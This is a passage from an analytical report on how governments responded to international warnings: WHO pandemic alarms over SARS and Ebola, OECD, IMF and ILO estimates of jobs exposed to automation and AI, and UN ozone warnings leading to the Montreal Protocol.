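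### The blunter warnings about SARS

When SARS spread in 2003, the WHO could not yet declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a power governments created only in 2005. It used its own discretion to warn people against travelling to Toronto and affected parts of China, according to Duck of Minerva (2020), a blog on international politics. SARS reached 29 countries and territories but ended in about six months, after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths.

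This message was more specific than the one in 2020. It told people to stay away from named places, and travellers could follow it without waiting for their governments to adopt a policy. In January 2020, the WHO asked every government to prepare and, on the information it had, recommended no travel restrictions.

The SARS virus was also much easier to stop. People did not pass it on until several days after they fell ill, and they were most infectious when their symptoms were worst, so health workers could find and isolate them in time. Covid-19 could spread before an infected person felt sick. The success against SARS is therefore weak evidence that blunter warnings would have contained Covid-19, although such warnings might have persuaded more people to stop travelling in February.

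Blunt warnings also have drawbacks. SARS caused economic losses of about $60 billion, though much of that would have occurred without the WHO's travel advice. It also hastened the conclusion of a decade of talks on new health regulations. In them, governments gave the WHO a formal alarm but set conditions for using it and discouraged unnecessary interference with travel and trade. In the Independent Panel's view, these rules "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

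### What an alarm sets off

The most careful test of whether governments react to a PHEIC is *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017), which studies the one the WHO declared over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014. The WHO advised against general bans on travel and trade. The paper used newspapers and government documents to record which of 194 countries imposed restrictions such as visa bans and flight cancellations, and when. Forty-four did, only two of them before the declaration and almost half within two weeks after it.

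Doctors Without Borders had called the epidemic unprecedented in March, long before the declaration, which makes it easier to separate the declaration's effect from the outbreak's. The number of new restrictions each day did not rise with the number of cases or deaths. After adjusting for cases, about 1.3 more countries a day imposed restrictions in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times. The increase remained when Worsnop adjusted for media coverage. Rich countries were no more likely than others to impose restrictions in those two weeks, which makes it less likely that their fears drove both the declaration and the restrictions.

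The main weakness is that other alarming events happened at the same time. Two infected American health workers began returning home on 2 August, and Spain had its first case on 7 August. Worsnop points out that the WHO's committee was already meeting by then. That suggests the Spanish case did not prompt the declaration, but it could still have frightened other governments into imposing restrictions. A second cluster of restrictions followed in October, just after a nurse caught Ebola in Texas. The declaration was probably one of several events that prompted restrictions.

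If so, an international alarm can move governments quickly, but not necessarily in the direction it recommends. The travel bans were a response to the WHO's alarm, but they do not count as uptake because they contradicted its advice. Such bans can also give countries a reason to hide their next outbreak, since they expect to lose trade and tourism if they report it. The WHO could have publicly named countries that ignored its advice, but it did not over Ebola, or over H1N1 flu in 2009, when 47 countries imposed barriers. It depends on those countries for money and cooperation.

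Useful help came more slowly than the bans. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* notes that six weeks passed between the 2014 declaration and the US government's commitment of $750 million and 3,000 military personnel. Total cases rose from about 1,100 to more than 6,500 in that time. A distant country loses little by imposing a ban and can do so overnight, whereas sending doctors and building clinics takes money, planning and people willing to go.

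Research on longer-term funding does not settle whether declarations make a difference. *Building systems for preparedness*, a review of research on public health agencies, cites several studies in which donors gave more during emergencies and less afterwards. But *Follow the money*, which tracked more than $165 billion of international preparedness funding from 2016 to 2022, found that investment in most kinds of preparedness stayed fairly stable. The exception was immunisation, whose share rose from 15 percent in 2021 to 40 percent in 2022 because of Covid-19 vaccination. This stability weakens the claim that preparedness spending always collapses between crises. It also gives little sign that the alarm of January 2020 changed what donors funded, apart from vaccines.

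### The Pandemic Agreement and other reforms

The Independent Panel asked governments to adopt a convention on pandemics within six months, but they took four years. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after three years of negotiations. Wars and the United States' withdrawal from the WHO had made the negotiations harder.

Countries cannot yet sign the agreement because negotiators left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, to an annex that is still unfinished. Under the proposed system, a country that found a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return countries would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies developed from them. In November 2026, countries were still negotiating the annex and promised to have it ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according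 to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Covid-19 explains much of the difficulty. By the spring of 2021, rich countries had secured enough vaccine to cover their populations twice over, while fewer than 1 percent of people in the poorest countries had received a dose. Developing countries have since pressed for binding contracts with drug companies. Anne-Claire Amprou, who co-chaired the original talks, said in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that long delays were risky because the diplomats and health experts who had been involved from the start would leave.

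Other reforms moved faster. In 2022 governments and foundations created the Pandemic Fund, based at the World Bank, to help poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. The amended health regulations, in force since September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alarm. Before that, when a PHEIC failed to get governments' attention, the WHO had to rely on the word "pandemic", which had no legal definition.

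| What the Independent Panel asked for in 2021 | Situation by November 2026 | Level of response |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic convention within six months | Adopted in 2025, but not yet open for signature | New process; no binding commitment yet |
| A faster and clearer system of alarms | Higher level of alarm added in 2025 | Measure in force, in part |
| $5–10 billion a year for preparedness, and up to $100 billion at short notice in a crisis | Pandemic Fund created in 2022; secure crisis funding still missing | Commitment of money, in part |

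*Levels assigned for this report. Funding request as described in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.*

As with the banking reforms after 2008, the pandemic did more than the earlier advice to make governments act. But even after millions of people had died, governments did not agree quickly on who should get vaccines in the next one.

### The verdict of May 2026

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, whose 2019 report had warned of a lethal respiratory pandemic, published its latest assessment on 18 May 2026. The Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concluded that "the world is not safer from pandemics". New programmes had improved some parts of preparedness, but political division, environmental damage and growing travel had offset the gains. Development aid was also falling to levels not seen since 2009.

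The most striking evidence concerned mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash. Vaccines reached the affected low-income countries almost two years after the outbreak began, even though an mpox vaccine already existed. Covid-19 vaccines had taken 17 months, including the time needed to invent them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Covid-19 threatened rich countries far more and attracted much more money. But it suggests that a vaccine does little for poor countries unless somebody has arranged in advance to pay for it and deliver it. The unfinished annex is partly about making those arrangements.

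The WHO gave a milder answer earlier in 2026. Asked whether the world was better prepared, it replied "both yes and no" (*World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*). The two verdicts are compatible, because countries can be better prepared and still less safe if the danger has grown faster. But the danger is much harder to measure than the preparations. The board, whose mandate ends in 2026, was also arguing for governments to create a permanent independent monitor.

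### The Ebola alarm of May 2026

The day before the board published its report, the WHO declared a PHEIC over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee, which agreed with him two days later (WHO (2026) gives his account). At the time, Congo had reported only eight confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected ones. The WHO raised the alarm much more quickly than in January 2020, but the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it.

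The WHO's advice on borders was unusually blunt. Its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) said that "No country should close its borders" and that such measures came from fear and had no basis in science. Two days later, Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travellers from the affected countries. Canada and the United States also imposed bans, and in July the United States stopped its own citizens in Congo from flying home commercially until they had spent 21 days in a third country. The European Union refused an American request to follow, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). Worsnop found much the same pattern in 2014.

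Uganda closed its border with Congo, as the German broadcaster DW reported, and postponed a religious festival that can attract two million people. It had no new Ebola cases between 16 July and late August. According to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), the committee praised Uganda's rapid control of the disease. Uganda followed only some of the WHO's advice, so its success does not show which measures worked.

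Money for Congo arrived late, although the WHO released $3.9 million from its contingency fund within three days of the declaration. On 5 June it announced a $518 million six-month plan, and Tedros admitted that "we are still playing catch-up" (The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026)). Two days later, the Associated Press' *Congo’s health workers treat Ebola without pay as WHO seeks resources* (2026) described staff working unpaid. By late August the UN had a wider, $2.13 billion plan, but donors had covered only 48 percent of it, and more than 2,744 people had died (The Brussels Times' *UN asks for $1.1 billion to fight Ebola in the DRC* (2026)).

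By 24 September, donors had raised over $2.9 billion (Cullinan, 2026, *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC's Ebola Outbreak*). The United States was the largest donor. This was a serious commitment, but it came four months after the alarm, when 3,779 people had already died, and some of it was still only pledged. By 17 November, 5,678 of the 11,613 people with confirmed cases had died. More money earlier would probably have helped, but the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

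One reaction began at once because its organisers had tied it to the alarm in advance. The "100 Days Mission" is an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. *Day Zero* (IPPS, 2026), published by the mission's secretariat, announced that the PHEIC had started the 100-day period, which ended on 25 August. On 27 November the WHO was still calling for faster research in the title of its recommendations (WHO, 2026).

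## OECD and IMF warnings about automation and jobs

Forecasts that machines will replace workers are much harder to check than warnings about an epidemic, which can be judged within months. The forecasts usually cover a decade or more, and jobs come and go for many other reasons. Since 2016, the OECD, the World Bank, the IMF and others have published headline estimates of the share of jobs that automation could affect, ranging from 9 percent to two-thirds. None of these estimates is a prediction of how many people will be out of work.

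### The sequence of estimates

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University started the debate by estimating that 47 percent of American workers had jobs that computers might be able to do within a decade or two. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* applied their approach to developing countries and concluded that technology could in principle automate two-thirds of jobs there, but that low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect.

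The OECD's first estimate was far lower. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the share of automatable jobs at 9 percent on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria and Germany. They thought automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, and expected the real difficulties to be rising inequality and retraining people with few qualifications. The OECD does not treat working papers like this one as its official view.

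In 2018, another OECD working paper, by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, raised the estimate to 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries, equivalent to over 66 million workers. A further 32 percent of jobs could change substantially, according to IZA World of Labor (2018), a website on labour economics. The share of jobs at high risk ran from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. MIT's *OECD estimates 14% of jobs at high risk of automation* reports that workers in fully automatable jobs were also less than a third as likely to have had recent on-the-job training as those in non-automatable ones. This finding was a better argument for government action than the 14 percent estimate, because it showed that the people who seemed to need training most were less likely to get it.

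By 2023 the OECD was issuing warnings in its own name. Its *Employment Outlook* that year estimated that 27 percent of jobs were in the occupations at highest risk of automation. In the chapter on AI and jobs, Green argued that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, made it necessary to prepare for possible disruption.

In January 2024, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues estimated in the IMF paper *Gen-AI* that AI would affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies, where more people do mental work. They counted jobs "exposed" to AI, including those in which it might make workers more productive, and expected roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit. The 60 percent therefore does not update the OECD's 14 percent, although the press often reports both as the share of jobs at risk.

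The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, published its own exposure index in 2025. The index combines a survey of workers, several rounds of expert discussion and scores that an AI assistant predicted for individual tasks, according to Aix-Marseille Université. One in four jobs worldwide had some exposure, and one in three in high-income countries, according to *ILO working paper*, a summary by the trade union EUI. In high-income countries, 9.6 percent of women's jobs were in the most exposed category, compared with 3.5 percent of men's, because women do more of the clerical work.

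| Year | Institution | Share of jobs | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | World Bank | Two-thirds in developing countries | Jobs that technology could take over |
| 2016 | OECD | 9% in 21 countries | Jobs with at least a 70% likelihood of automation |
| 2018 | OECD | 14% in 32 countries, plus 32% | Jobs above 70%, plus those between 50% and 70% |
| 2023 | OECD | 27% | Jobs in the highest-risk occupations |
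| 2024 | IMF | Almost 40% worldwide, about 60% in advanced economies | Jobs exposed to AI, including those it may help |
| 2025 | ILO | 25% worldwide, about 33% in high-income countries | Jobs with some exposure to generative AI |

The latest figures have not settled the matter. In October 2026, the IMF's managing director repeated the 40 and 60 percent figures in a statement that also covered AI's risks to the financial system (Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*). That year the OECD released another measure, which compares AI's abilities in nine areas with what each occupation requires. In *The OECD AI exposure measure*, AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing, and is furthest from meeting those of work that depends on judgement, responsibility and understanding other people.

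### Why one labour market can yield 9 percent or 47 percent

Frey and Osborne used an American database that describes the tasks in each occupation. They asked machine-learning researchers which occupations computers could take over, and kept the 70 answers the researchers felt surest about. They used these answers to build a statistical model that estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations from nine features, such as originality and manual dexterity. They labelled every occupation above 70 percent "high risk" and counted everyone who worked in it.

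Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers describe their own tasks, to estimate the probability of automation separately for each worker. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of those clerks worked without any group work or face-to-face contact. Among shop assistants, whom Frey and Osborne had put at 92 percent, only 4 percent worked without either.

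An imaginary town with 100 workers shows how much this matters. It has 47 clerks and 53 nurses. Nine of the clerks only process forms, while the other 38 also deal with customers.

| Workers | Number | Score by occupation | Score by individual job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who only process forms | 9 | 72% | 89% |
| Clerks who also deal with customers | 38 | 72% | 68% |
| Nurses | 53 | 10% | 10% |
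| **Share of workers above 70%** | | **47%** | **9%** |

The clerks' average score is 72 percent in both columns. Scoring the whole occupation puts all 47 clerks just above the cutoff, while scoring each job separately puts 38 of them just below it. If the town's economist lowered the cutoff to 65 percent, both methods would put 47 percent of the town's workers above it.

The OECD's estimate of the share of jobs at high risk of automation is sensitive to the threshold used. Lowering its 2018 threshold from a 70 to a 50 percent probability of automation would raise the share from 14 to 46 percent, close to the figure that the OECD's researchers had set out to correct. The OECD itself has combined the jobs above 70 percent with those between 50 and 70 percent and written that almost half of all jobs might face significant change.

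Differences in tasks may not explain the whole drop from 47 to 9 percent. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so Arntz and colleagues had to infer which of several Frey and Osborne scores best fitted each worker. Statistical models of this kind tend to pull scores towards the middle, which leaves fewer above a high threshold. For the 2018 estimate, the researchers used Canadian data with more detailed occupations (Quintini, 2019, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*). The 9 percent figure is better seen as the result of different methodological choices than as a correction of the 47 percent.

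Both OECD papers also relied on the judgements of Frey and Osborne's experts about what machines could do. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) points out that experts at the time expected machines to remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work, and so underestimated generative AI. Some newer studies ask an AI model whether it could do a task at least as well as a person in half the time. This brings the estimates up to date, but the model may overestimate its abilities or lack information about how real offices work.

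The change of method reversed which workers appeared most at risk. The correlation between an occupation's wages and its Frey and Osborne score is about −0.56 (on a scale from −1 to 1), so the risk seemed to fall mostly on low-paid workers. For measures designed around AI, the correlations range from about 0.18 to 0.54, which suggests that better-paid workers are more exposed. A government that relied on the 2018 figures might have retrained factory workers for office jobs, which are among the closest to what AI can already do, according to the OECD's 2026 measure.

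### Exposure and job loss

Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why their 9 percent figure was not a forecast of job losses. Firms adopt technology slowly because of its cost, the law and public resistance. Workers can switch to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs. New technology also creates jobs, because people must build and run it and because it makes firms more competitive. The ILO makes a similar point about the newer measures, which show what AI could do but not whether a firm would find it profitable to use.

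News reports tend to drop this distinction. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) said the OECD had identified who faced the "most immediate displacement risk", although the OECD's measure shows only how closely AI's abilities match a job. Such measures may be less accurate in poorer countries. Gmyrek and Viollaz found in an ILO working paper that workers there do far less non-routine analytical work than the standard measures assume, even in occupations rated as highly exposed.

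The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* revisited the jobs the organisation had once considered at risk. It found that employment grew in all 21 countries studied in the decade after 2012, and grew faster in countries that had faced higher risk in 2012. Within countries, though, employment grew by only 6 percent in high-risk occupations, compared with 18 percent in low-risk ones. The risk scores helped identify which occupations would grow slowly, but were no use for predicting whether a country would lose jobs overall.

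People with little education became even more concentrated in the high-risk occupations. Their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* attributes this largely to a decline in their number. This is less comforting than the total, since older workers may have retired from shrinking occupations without anyone retraining. The comparison also predates generative AI, so it is weak evidence about clerical or professional work in the 2020s.

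### What governments were asked to do, and what they did

The institutions mostly asked for more adult training, especially for people with few qualifications. The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2019* also called for better social protection for people outside permanent jobs and for training rights that workers keep when they change employers. Georgieva's similar list from 2026 includes teaching people to use AI, maintaining unemployment insurance, expanding retraining and making sure that taxes do not unduly favour or discourage automation. These recommendations have no amounts or deadlines, so a government could claim to be following most of them already.

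Several governments did have large programmes, but the dates make it hard to credit the warnings.

| Programme | Key decisions | Level of response | Connection to the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's personal training account | Opened in 2015, reformed in 2018 | Measure in force | Began before the OECD and World Bank estimates |
| Singapore's SkillsFuture | Announced in 2015, expanded in 2024 | Measure in force | Began before the OECD and World Bank estimates |
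| EU adult-training target | Set in 2021 | New process | Came afterwards, but succeeded an older target |
| EU recommendation on learning accounts | Adopted in 2022 | New process | Came afterwards; may have drawn on OECD research |
| US Trade Adjustment Assistance | Began in 1962, closed to new workers in 2022 | Measure withdrawn | Opposite of the advice |

*Levels assigned for this report.*

France gives each worker a training account that stays with them when they change jobs. Parliament created it through laws passed in 2013 and 2014, replacing an individual training right that dated from 2004. A 2018 reform, which converted the credit from hours to euros, came a few months after the OECD's 14 percent estimate. But Emmanuel Macron had promised to overhaul training in his 2017 election campaign, so the estimate can at most have helped him defend a plan he already had. In 2024 the government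 started charging most users €100 per course, partly to control costs.

Singapore announced SkillsFuture in its 2015 budget and gave every citizen aged 25 or over a S$500 training credit from January 2016. The programme was part of a long effort to raise productivity in a small country with an ageing workforce. In October 2023, before the IMF published its note on AI, the government proposed a large top-up for mid-career workers. The finance minister announced a further S$4,000 credit for citizens aged 40 and over a month after the note, and they received it in May 2024.

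The EU's measures look more like a response to the warnings. In 2021, its leaders endorsed a target for 60 percent of adults to take part in training every year by 2030. In 2022, member governments adopted a recommendation that each country set up individual learning accounts. Both measures cited the digital transition, and the OECD had studied such accounts. However, the EU had been setting targets for adult learning since the early 2000s. Under its previous target, 15 percent of adults were to have taken part in learning in the past four weeks by 2020, but only about 9 percent had done so that year. Neither of the new measures is binding, and France already had an account of the recommended kind. The OECD probably influenced the design of the measures more than the decision to act on training.

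While the OECD and IMF were issuing these warnings, the US Congress let a retraining programme lapse. Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for training and income support for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when its renewal stalled in a dispute over trade policy. The programme had never covered people displaced by machines, so its lapse doesn't show that Congress rejected the automation forecasts. Still, it reduced the number of workers who could get this kind of help, when the institutions wanted governments to extend it to more.

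The pandemic did more than the automation warnings to widen safety nets. In March 2020, the US Congress extended unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers, much as the OECD had advised, but it ended the scheme in September 2021 as the crisis eased. As with the emergency health fund after Ebola, governments acted on a familiar idea when a crisis made it urgent.

Comparison with less exposed countries also doesn't suggest that the warnings led to action. If estimated risk had driven policy, the most exposed countries should have expanded training most. Yet Norway had one of the lowest risk estimates in 2018 and has one of the highest rates of adult training.

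### Whether more adults received training

The Survey of Adult Skills also provides the best international evidence on whether more adults are taking part in learning. OECD's *Where, what and how are adults learning?* compares the 2023 survey with the previous round, held in most countries in 2012. In 2023, about two in five adults had taken part in job-related learning in the past year. The share ranged from 13 percent in Korea to 58 percent in Finland and Norway. Among the 27 countries in both rounds, participation rose significantly only in Estonia and Ireland, by around 5 percentage points. It fell by 26 points in Korea and 11 in Singapore, and did not change significantly in France or the United States.

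Singapore's result is the most surprising, because its earlier survey dates from 2015, just before people could use the SkillsFuture credit. But the OECD changed its questions between the rounds. The first survey asked separately about different kinds of short courses, while the second used a single question, so people may have recalled fewer of them. Two European surveys suggest a better trend. One shows participation in the EU rising from 40 to 47 percent over a decade, though it includes courses unrelated to work. The other shows nearly flat participation until a recent rise to 13 percent in 2023, which partly coincides with a change in the survey's method.

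The questions about formal education (courses that lead to a recognised qualification) changed little, so the answers are safer to compare. Participation fell by more than 2 percentage points on average, and by at least 5 in Singapore. No country had a significant increase. Some of this decline may be harmless, since many governments have encouraged students to finish their degrees younger, and older populations contain fewer people of student age. Still, there is no sign in these figures of the large expansion in retraining that the institutions wanted.

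Most of the training adults receive would not prepare them for a new occupation. Among short job-related courses, 42 percent last a day or less and only 4 percent last more than a month. The most common subject is health and safety, at 18 percent, followed by computer skills at 14 percent. Gaps in participation between social groups have narrowed in places, but the OECD attributes this to steeper declines among men, high earners and the highly educated. Programmes such as France's and Singapore's are in force, but on these figures they have not visibly raised total national participation. Participation might have been lower without them, and some people may have used public credits for courses their employers would otherwise have bought.

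### Neglect or reasonable doubt

Governments may have neglected a real risk, or they may have seen no fall in employment after a decade of alarming forecasts and decided to spend the money elsewhere.

Overall job market figures for 2026 support the doubters. Employment in OECD countries reached a record 670 million in May, and unemployment had been at or below 5 percent for more than four years (OECD, 2026). Georgieva warned in October that work was changing, but wrote that there was so far "no apparent impact on the job market". Heavy government borrowing in 2016 to prepare for mass unemployment would have been a serious mistake.

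The argument that these warnings have been neglected rests mostly on evidence about young people. The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) reports that unemployment among recent graduates has risen relative to the rest of the working-age population in every country it analysed. It cites several studies in which generative AI seems to have hurt people at the start of their careers more than others, and several that found no significant effect on employment. IMF research cited by Georgieva found that employers' demand in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 10 percent in Asia and the Pacific.

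The OECD's economists doubt that AI is the main cause of young people's difficulties. The gap for graduates began widening before the pandemic and did not widen faster once firms began using language models in earnest around late 2023. Job advertisements in highly exposed occupations show no break in trend at that point either, even for junior positions in the United States. Many exposed jobs are in finance, information and business services, where firms cut hiring quickly when borrowing becomes expensive or the economy weakens. Researchers who compare exposed jobs with others could therefore mistake the effects of an economic slowdown for those of AI.

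This is a good reason for caution, but the OECD's test could miss a real effect. It uses the hiring of AI specialists on LinkedIn as a stand-in for how much firms use AI, and it smooths the unemployment and job-advertisement figures over four quarters. A gradual change, or one confined to a few occupations, would be hard to detect. The OECD calls the conclusion preliminary, and its data stop in the first half of 2026, while AI has kept improving and spreading. The ILO director-general's report, *A moment of choice* (2026), likewise describes the evidence on employment as "still partial and evolving".

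The doubters were right about the total number of jobs up to mid-2026, but that does not justify the weak response on training. Arntz and colleagues predicted that most jobs would survive but still recommended retraining people with few qualifications. Slow growth in high-risk occupations and the finding that workers in automatable jobs got the least training both supported part of their concern. Governments could have acted on that advice without believing any forecast of mass unemployment. The institutions made this harder by emphasising percentages that changed every few years, along with the workers identified as at risk, which gave labour ministries little help in deciding whom to train or for what.

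## UN warnings about the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The warnings about automation gave labour ministries percentages but no targets or deadlines. The UN's warnings about the ozone layer were also vague at first, but they ended in a treaty that set targets and deadlines. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that destroy ozone, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. This is the strongest success among the eight cases. How much credit the UN deserves is less clear, because American regulators, the chemical industry and a hole in the ozone layer all added to the pressure for action.

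### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, above the weather, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are extremely stable, which makes them nonflammable and nontoxic. That stability also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, destroying thousands of molecules. The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring, because reactions on the particles of very cold clouds turn chlorine into more destructive forms. Chlorine from these compounds can stay in the atmosphere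 for decades to centuries, according to NASA, so governments that waited for visible harm would have to live with it for a long time.

### A decade of research plans

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, described this danger in 1974. UN bodies took it up quickly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, says it issued its first scientific statement on the subject in 1975. In April that year, the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) backed a programme on the ozone layer proposed by its executive director, Mostafa Tolba.

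In March 1977, experts from governments and other organisations met in Washington and adopted a plan, reprinted as UNEP's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981). The plan called for research into ozone levels, the effects of ozone loss, and the costs and benefits of controls. UNEP's council then created a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer to review the work. UNEP recorded that delegates from 11 countries and the Chemical Manufacturers Association attended the committee's 1979 session, so the industry could hear the evidence first-hand.

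None of this called for cuts in production, but in April 1980 UNEP's council recommended that countries reduce their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types (UNEP, 1981). The scientific case was still mostly theoretical. *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (UNEP, 1981) stated that the ultimate test of the theory was to detect long-term changes in ozone itself, which nobody had yet done. The committee prepared this paper for treaty negotiators, who first met in Stockholm in January 1982.

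Negotiators took three years to produce the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed countries to cooperate on research and monitoring but required no cuts in CFCs. The convention counts as a new process on the five-level scale. Talks on cuts had stalled because each side proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which its factories were far from reaching.

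### The assessment of 1985–86 and the first cuts

Earlier assessments by national academies and agencies had disagreed. The US National Academy of Sciences alone had estimated the eventual loss of ozone at 16.5 percent in 1979 and at 2 to 4 percent in 1984. The WMO, NASA, UNEP and several other agencies therefore organised a single international review, written by about 150 scientists and published in three volumes in 1986. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* found that the amount of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air had nearly doubled in ten years. It estimated that the world would lose about 9 percent of its ozone by the second half of the 21st century if emissions continued at the 1980 rate.

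The review did not recommend a specific cut, so by the definitions used here it was closer to a forecast than a warning. Tolba made the call to action. In April 1987 he had scientists compare their computer models at a meeting in Würzburg, West Germany. The models agreed well enough for him to tell negotiators that they could no longer use scientific disagreement as a reason to delay.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to do the following:

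- hold their production and use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989
- cut them by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998
- hold halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, at 1986 levels from 1992.

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years to comply. The treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so that early joiners would not have to cut back while their competitors did not.

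The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop exporting to them. Members also restricted imports of goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out while most large producers joined would lose its suppliers and its customers.

### Separating the causes

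The UN had little to do with American action on spray cans. *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, from the US oceans and atmosphere agency NOAA, recounts that the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978, and that Canada, Norway and Sweden also began phasing them out. But US regulators had said they intended to act in October 1976, five months before the Washington meeting, and many shoppers had already switched to other products. The European Community agreed on its capacity limit, along with a 30 percent cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans, a month before UNEP's recommendation of April 1980. All these countries had access to the same UN reports, yet they adopted very different policies. Domestic politics explains government policy until 1985 much better than the UN's warnings do.

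American policy also helped produce the treaty. Environmental campaigners had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make it regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and the agency had agreed to reach a decision by late 1987. Members of Congress were proposing to restrict imports from countries that did nothing about CFCs. American companies therefore expected new rules at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors as well.

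The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public, but the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol agreed to leave it out of their calculations. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Nobody had yet shown that CFCs were responsible. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told a Senate committee that scientists had regarded the hole as an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes (Benedick, 2005). In the month that governments signed the treaty, researchers flying instruments into the hole found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone, but they published it afterwards.

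The ozone hole probably made it harder for politicians to oppose a treaty, even if it didn't affect the cuts the treaty required. It had a clearer effect on the next round of cuts. By the time governments met in London in 1990, scientists had linked the hole to CFCs and found that ozone was also declining over the heavily populated northern hemisphere.

Companies looked for CFC substitutes mostly when regulation seemed likely. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for replacements in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it announced it would support an international limit on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but that they would cost more, so customers would not buy them unless governments restricted CFCs.

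The Vienna Convention's preamble cites the 1977 plan, which shows that negotiators knew of the plan but not that it persuaded them. The UN bodies were most important as organisers. UNEP kept governments talking through years of deadlock and, with the WMO, helped produce a scientific review that all sides accepted. Without the UN, the United States would probably still have tightened its own rules, but 24 countries and the European Community would have been much less likely to agree on a treaty less than two and a half years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

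### Why historians disagree

Benedick's book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) credits scientists, Tolba and determined American diplomacy. It mainly argues that governments accepted costs to prevent a harm they could not yet prove. Benedick also told the Senate committee of an "unexpected late controversy" inside the US administration, where some officials wanted a much weaker treaty. He knew the negotiations better than almost anyone, but he was a negotiator describing his own work, so he was likely to notice the influence of negotiation.

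Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), used archives and interviews to ask why the same basic theory had little effect in 1980 and a large one in 1986. He argues that governments respond more to an authoritative assessment than to research itself. While several reviews competed, each side could quote the one it liked, but once there was a single international review, opponents of controls had to argue within its findings. The effect of the review's authority is hard to isolate, however, because its findings and the circumstances had also changed. The 1986 review's estimate of ozone loss was well above the American academy's 1984 estimate, CFC production was growing again after a slump, and the ozone hole had appeared.

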